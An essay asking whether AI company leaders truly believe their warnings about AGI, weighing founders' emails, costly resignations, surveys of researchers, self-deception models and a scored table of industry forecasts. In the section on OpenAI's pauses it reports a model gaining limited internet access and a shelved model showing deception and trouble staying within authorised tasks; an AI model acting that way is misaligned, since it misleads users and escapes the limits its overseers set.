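PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed to build "the first general AI" and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk answered "Agree on all." The email was private, but Altman was pitching for money from Musk, who was frightened of AGI and eventually gave $38 million.

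In 2017 OpenAI's founders quarrelled over who would control AGI. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, told Musk that they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of it. They risked losing Musk, their largest donor, over this, which would be odd if they talked about AGI only to attract investors. But founders also fight over control of ordinary companies they expect to be valuable.

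Some of the notes are about personal wealth and power. One from August 2017, which PC Gamer thinks Brockman wrote, reads, "What will take me to $1B?" In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and his colleagues could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they turned it into a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". An undated note, which PC Gamer guesses Altman wrote in about 2018, reads, "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad". Hedley later recalled that whenever he explained his plan for cooperation, Brockman asked how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

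Altman told Musk in August 2018 that he would probably take no shares in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, but might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that was not AGI. Someone who privately considered AGI a fantasy would have expected that outcome and had good reason to ask for shares at once. However, Altman was again writing to Musk, whose good opinion he wanted. Several witnesses, including two former OpenAI board members, also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, so his word alone is weak evidence of what he believed.

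The papers suggest that the founders wanted AGI, feared that the wrong person would control it and hoped to become rich or powerful. None of the passages PC Gamer quotes resembles the tobacco executive's memo about selling doubt, though Musk's lawyers would probably have liked to find one in which Altman or Brockman called AGI a useful fiction. But most of these papers date from 2015 to 2018, before OpenAI had much to sell, so they can't show what its executives say to each other now.

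More recently, Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, they play down their fear in public, the opposite of what critics who accuse them of hype would expect. He is only one witness, but Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar statements from people who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anna Wang, who had worked at the last two, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Colleagues who disagreed had less reason to reply, so the collection does not show how common the view was.

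### Resignations that cost money

A costly signal is an act that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not mean it. Alexander gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back, but he could not have counted on that when he refused, so the risk he took is still evidence that he was sincere.

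Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. Alexander thinks the options were probably worth millions of dollars.

Coxon's post on X received 28 times as many views as a well-known resignation from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), and by the next evening he was on CNN. Fame can lead to a book or a career as a campaigner, but a fame-seeker could have waited two months, collected his options and then published the same warning. Giving up the options did make Coxon more believable. It is conceivable that he did it for that reason, though it would have been a very expensive way to gain credibility.

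These resignations are strong evidence of what the people who resigned believe, but weaker evidence of what Altman and Amodei believe, since both stayed. But Coxon said his former colleagues shared his fear, and Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. paddo reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

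It is hard to say whether such agreement cost Hubinger and Amodei anything. Both had a financial interest in Anthropic, and they spoke shortly before its share offering. Their warnings would have hurt them financially if investors were frightened, but helped them if investors were impressed. Their statements were therefore costly only if the advertising theory is false, so using them to refute that theory would be circular. Coxon's lost options were a cost whether or not the theory is true.

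Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the share offering made them rich. Nobody was offering him that trade, so he gave up nothing by saying so, though he may have meant it.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was stopping some reinforcement learning for two weeks. That November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them had gained limited access to the internet.

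The second pause lasted 11 days, or 3% of a year. A delay of that length matters in a close race, but OpenAI could still sell its existing models. The pause also followed a specific failure. A chemical company would shut a leaking plant even if its directors did not expect a global catastrophe, perhaps mainly because of the lawsuits. The pauses show that OpenAI took accidents seriously, but they show little about whether it expects a superintelligence to kill everyone.

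OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that The Wall Street Journal had described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost perhaps a month or two of sales.

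A model that deceives its users is a bad product as well as a possible danger, so ordinary quality control could also explain this decision. The announcement made OpenAI look careful but also disclosed to customers that its newest model had been untrustworthy. A developer would reveal more about its beliefs by withholding a model that customers would love and that worried only the safety researchers.

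### Researchers outside the leading companies

Researchers who don't earn developers' pay also worry about catastrophe, which suggests that pay isn't the only reason developers warn of it. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

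The wording of such questions matters. In the previous year's survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors asked. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part and complained that the survey had not specified how AI would cause extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers worry about extinction from AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate her methods.

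A survey that let researchers answer in their own words gave a very different impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers were invited to take part in the summer of 2024. Only 3% of responses named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 5% named hype.

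The two results are compatible. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked for a number, but worry more about fraud because it is already happening. Or she may never have thought about extinction and pick 10% because it sounds small. The open question shows what researchers think of unprompted, and Grace's question shows what they say when they have to consider extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared people in companies with people in universities:

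| Answer | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried about existential risk | about 3% | about 3% |
| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Most worried about environmental harm | 0% | 2% |

The first row comes from RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which reports that the 3% figure was consistent across academia and industry. About 3,700 people answered the question, and nearly a quarter of the sample worked outside universities. If company researchers had named existential risk twice as often as academics, the survey would very probably have detected the difference. Working in industry does not seem to make people fear extinction more. But most respondents did not work for OpenAI or Anthropic, where the rewards for believing in AGI are far larger.

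Company researchers were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They may have been defending their own work, though they might instead know their products better.

Both surveys date from 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

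Hinton and Bengio are the best-known people warning about AI who don't lead an AI company. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak about the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe: 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio, 10–25% for Amodei and less than 0.01% for LeCun. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

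Amodei's estimate is therefore about the same as those of two eminent scientists who do not share his financial interests. LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company, is the least worried of the four. Hinton and Bengio do have some personal stake, since inventors become more important if their invention changes the world, but the same applies to LeCun. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit. Two days after Coxon resigned, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

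### How honest people can form a biased group

The bias from selection can be large. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of AGI in 20 years. A thousand researchers study it honestly but make random errors, so their forecasts follow a bell curve around 20 years with a standard deviation of six. If the 50 who expect AGI soonest start a company, their average forecast will be about seven and a half years. They could all sincerely believe their forecasts, even though the average is more than twelve years earlier than the evidence supports.

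The company would then look unanimous to a visitor, and its staff might take their agreement as evidence that they are right. Asking the other 950 researchers as well would correct for this. The 50 may still be right in a particular case, since the average researcher can be mistaken too.

The researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues were similarly divided. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. A company that hires from only one of these groups will hear very little of the other's views.

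### How a person can come to believe what pays

In *Mindful Economics* (2016), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain that people may value a belief because it is useful, for example because it keeps them working, or simply because it is pleasant to hold. People may then avoid, explain away or forget information that threatens the belief. This leads them to make worse decisions, so they can be expected to deceive themselves most when a mistake would do them little harm personally.

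An earlier paper of theirs, from 2002, contains a simple model of this. Suppose a researcher initially gives a probability *q* that her company's safety method works. If it does not work, she will come across a warning sign, but she takes it in and remembers it only with probability *λ*. If she remembers no warning sign, the probability that the method works is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *λ*))

With *q* at 50% and *λ* at 1, she can be certain that the method works, because she would have remembered any sign of failure. If she explains away eight warning signs in ten, *λ* is 0.2 and she should be only 56% confident that the method works. She will not fool herself much if she knows that she does this, but if she thinks she is perfectly objective, she will be certain on the same evidence.

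The model's conditions fit an employee of an AI company well. One researcher's opinion hardly changes whether AI goes well, so being wrong does her little harm, while doubting her employer could harm her a great deal. Bénabou argued in a 2013 paper on groupthink that denial spreads when other people's denial makes the truth worse to face. If a researcher's colleagues will keep building a dangerous system whatever she thinks, admitting the danger to herself only makes her dread it.

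The theory predicts that developers will think AI is momentous, their own company is unusually responsible and the danger is manageable, but it does not predict every claim they make. Hubinger's reply to Coxon fits the second prediction, since he wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", but it contradicts the third. A chance above 10% that one's own industry will kill everyone within a decade is not a comforting thought, though it could still attract someone who wants to be at the centre of history.

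Sincerity is therefore a poor guarantee of accuracy. The evidence against outright lying is fairly good for Amodei and very good for Coxon, but old transcripts and lost options can't rule out selection or self-deception. Forecasts are a better check on these because they can be compared with what happened, regardless of what anyone believed.

### Technical forecasts

Company leaders made many dated predictions between 2023 and 2025. Six of the best known were about what AI would be able to do:

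| Date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei: in two to three years, AI may be able to supply all the missing steps for a biological attack | Unclear |
| August 2023 | Amodei: in two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Roughly right |
| April 2024 | Musk: AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Wrong |
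| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg: AI that can work as a mid-level engineer, probably in 2025 | Too early |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months, and may write essentially all of it in twelve | Too early |
| June 2025 | Altman: 2026 will likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights | Right |

Musk's forecast clearly failed. When ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. That November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with an adapted one. The forecast now looks less foolish than it did in March, but excelling at one test is not the same as being smarter than the smartest human.

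Zuckerberg's prediction was also too early. In April 2026, the best models could complete software tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks would take a skilled person about an hour and a half or less, whereas engineers have to manage projects that last for weeks. By December, models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Amodei made his prediction about code at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, but did not specify whose code he meant. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so the forecast was perhaps a year early if he meant companies like his own. It was much further off if he meant the whole world. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a little over 60% of American computing and publishing firms used AI at all.

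Altman's prediction is the clearest success. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to December.

The forecast about biological attacks, the only warning among the six, is the hardest to judge, partly because nobody can responsibly test it by letting people attempt an attack. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, Hong and colleagues found that AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of laboratory tasks. But the models of late 2026 are far better, and Anthropic already applies the precautions it designed for models that could help people make known biological weapons.

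Independent forecasters were usually more cautious than the companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the panel's longer timelines with those of industry leaders, who expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. One commenter argued that this summary misreported the survey question, so the figure may be unreliable.

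The panel also forecast whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave this an 81% chance and the most pessimistic quarter 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so the event they were forecasting happened about a year later.

A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The optimists score 0.04 and the pessimists 0.49. One event can't show who forecasts better in general, but this one counts heavily against the pessimists.

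Other outsiders also expected slower progress than occurred. When the research group Epoch AI introduced its FrontierMath test in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao thought the problems would resist AI for at least several years. In September 2026, Epoch declared a later, harder tier of the test saturated. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than researchers had estimated the year before.

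Forecasters have been moving towards the companies' dates. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) said 2028, and the public said 2037. In November Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

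The sceptics' record is mixed. Gary Marcus said in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and it has since produced most of the results described above. But he correctly forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2025, although Musk thought it probably would. Company leaders have generally been right about the direction of AI capabilities but have predicted advances too early, while most outsiders who disagreed with them expected too little progress.

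### Economic forecasts

AI company leaders have been worse at predicting how AI would affect other businesses. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 16% of American employees used AI at work every day.

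In his best-known economic forecast, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that American white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and named AI as a possible cause. That is a small share of the tens of millions of such jobs, but the two organizations attributed the decline to companies not hiring, which would hurt entry-level workers first.

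Developers have forecast their sales better than their costs. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025, and the company took in about $13 billion. The Information reported in October 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. The two figures may measure losses somewhat differently, but accounting differences would not easily explain such a large gap.

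Marcus correctly predicted that profits from AI models would remain modest or nonexistent in 2025. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. That forecast has eight years left, but he assumed that AI would profitably take over only about 5% of tasks, which already looks low given what AI can do.

The two records differ partly because a laboratory can improve a model by itself, while a hospital has to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and persuade its insurers before the model changes anything. Executives who see the model every day may forget how long those steps take. They also gain more from promising quick profits than from describing slow adoption, so motivated belief could contribute to their underestimating the delay.

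### Why famous forecasts mislead

Forecasts usually become famous because they were bold, and stay famous because they turned out to be spectacularly right or wrong. If an executive makes 40 predictions and gets half of them right, a critic can write an accurate article about five failures, and an admirer can do the same with five successes. Six well-known forecasts are not a representative sample either, so two successes among them do not mean that executives are right a third of the time.

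Forecasts about the same technology also tend to succeed or fail together. If AI improves faster than most people expect, nearly every optimist will seem to have good judgement, including those who guessed. Six correct forecasts in one fast year are therefore closer to one piece of evidence of good judgement than to six. A sceptic's record can mislead too, since someone who predicts each January that AGI will not arrive that year will be right every year until it does.

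Many forecasts are also worded too loosely to be proven wrong. Amodei said that AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level jobs, which will in a sense remain true even if it eliminates none. Altman wrote in September 2024 only that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which means between December 2032 and June 2038 if "a few" is three to five.

A fair test of an executive's predictions would start with every interview and essay the executive published in a given year. People who did not know the outcomes would extract each prediction, note its deadline and convert words such as "likely" into probabilities by a fixed rule. They would then score the executive against independent forecasters who had answered the same questions at the same time. Executives could make this much easier by publishing their probabilities every January.
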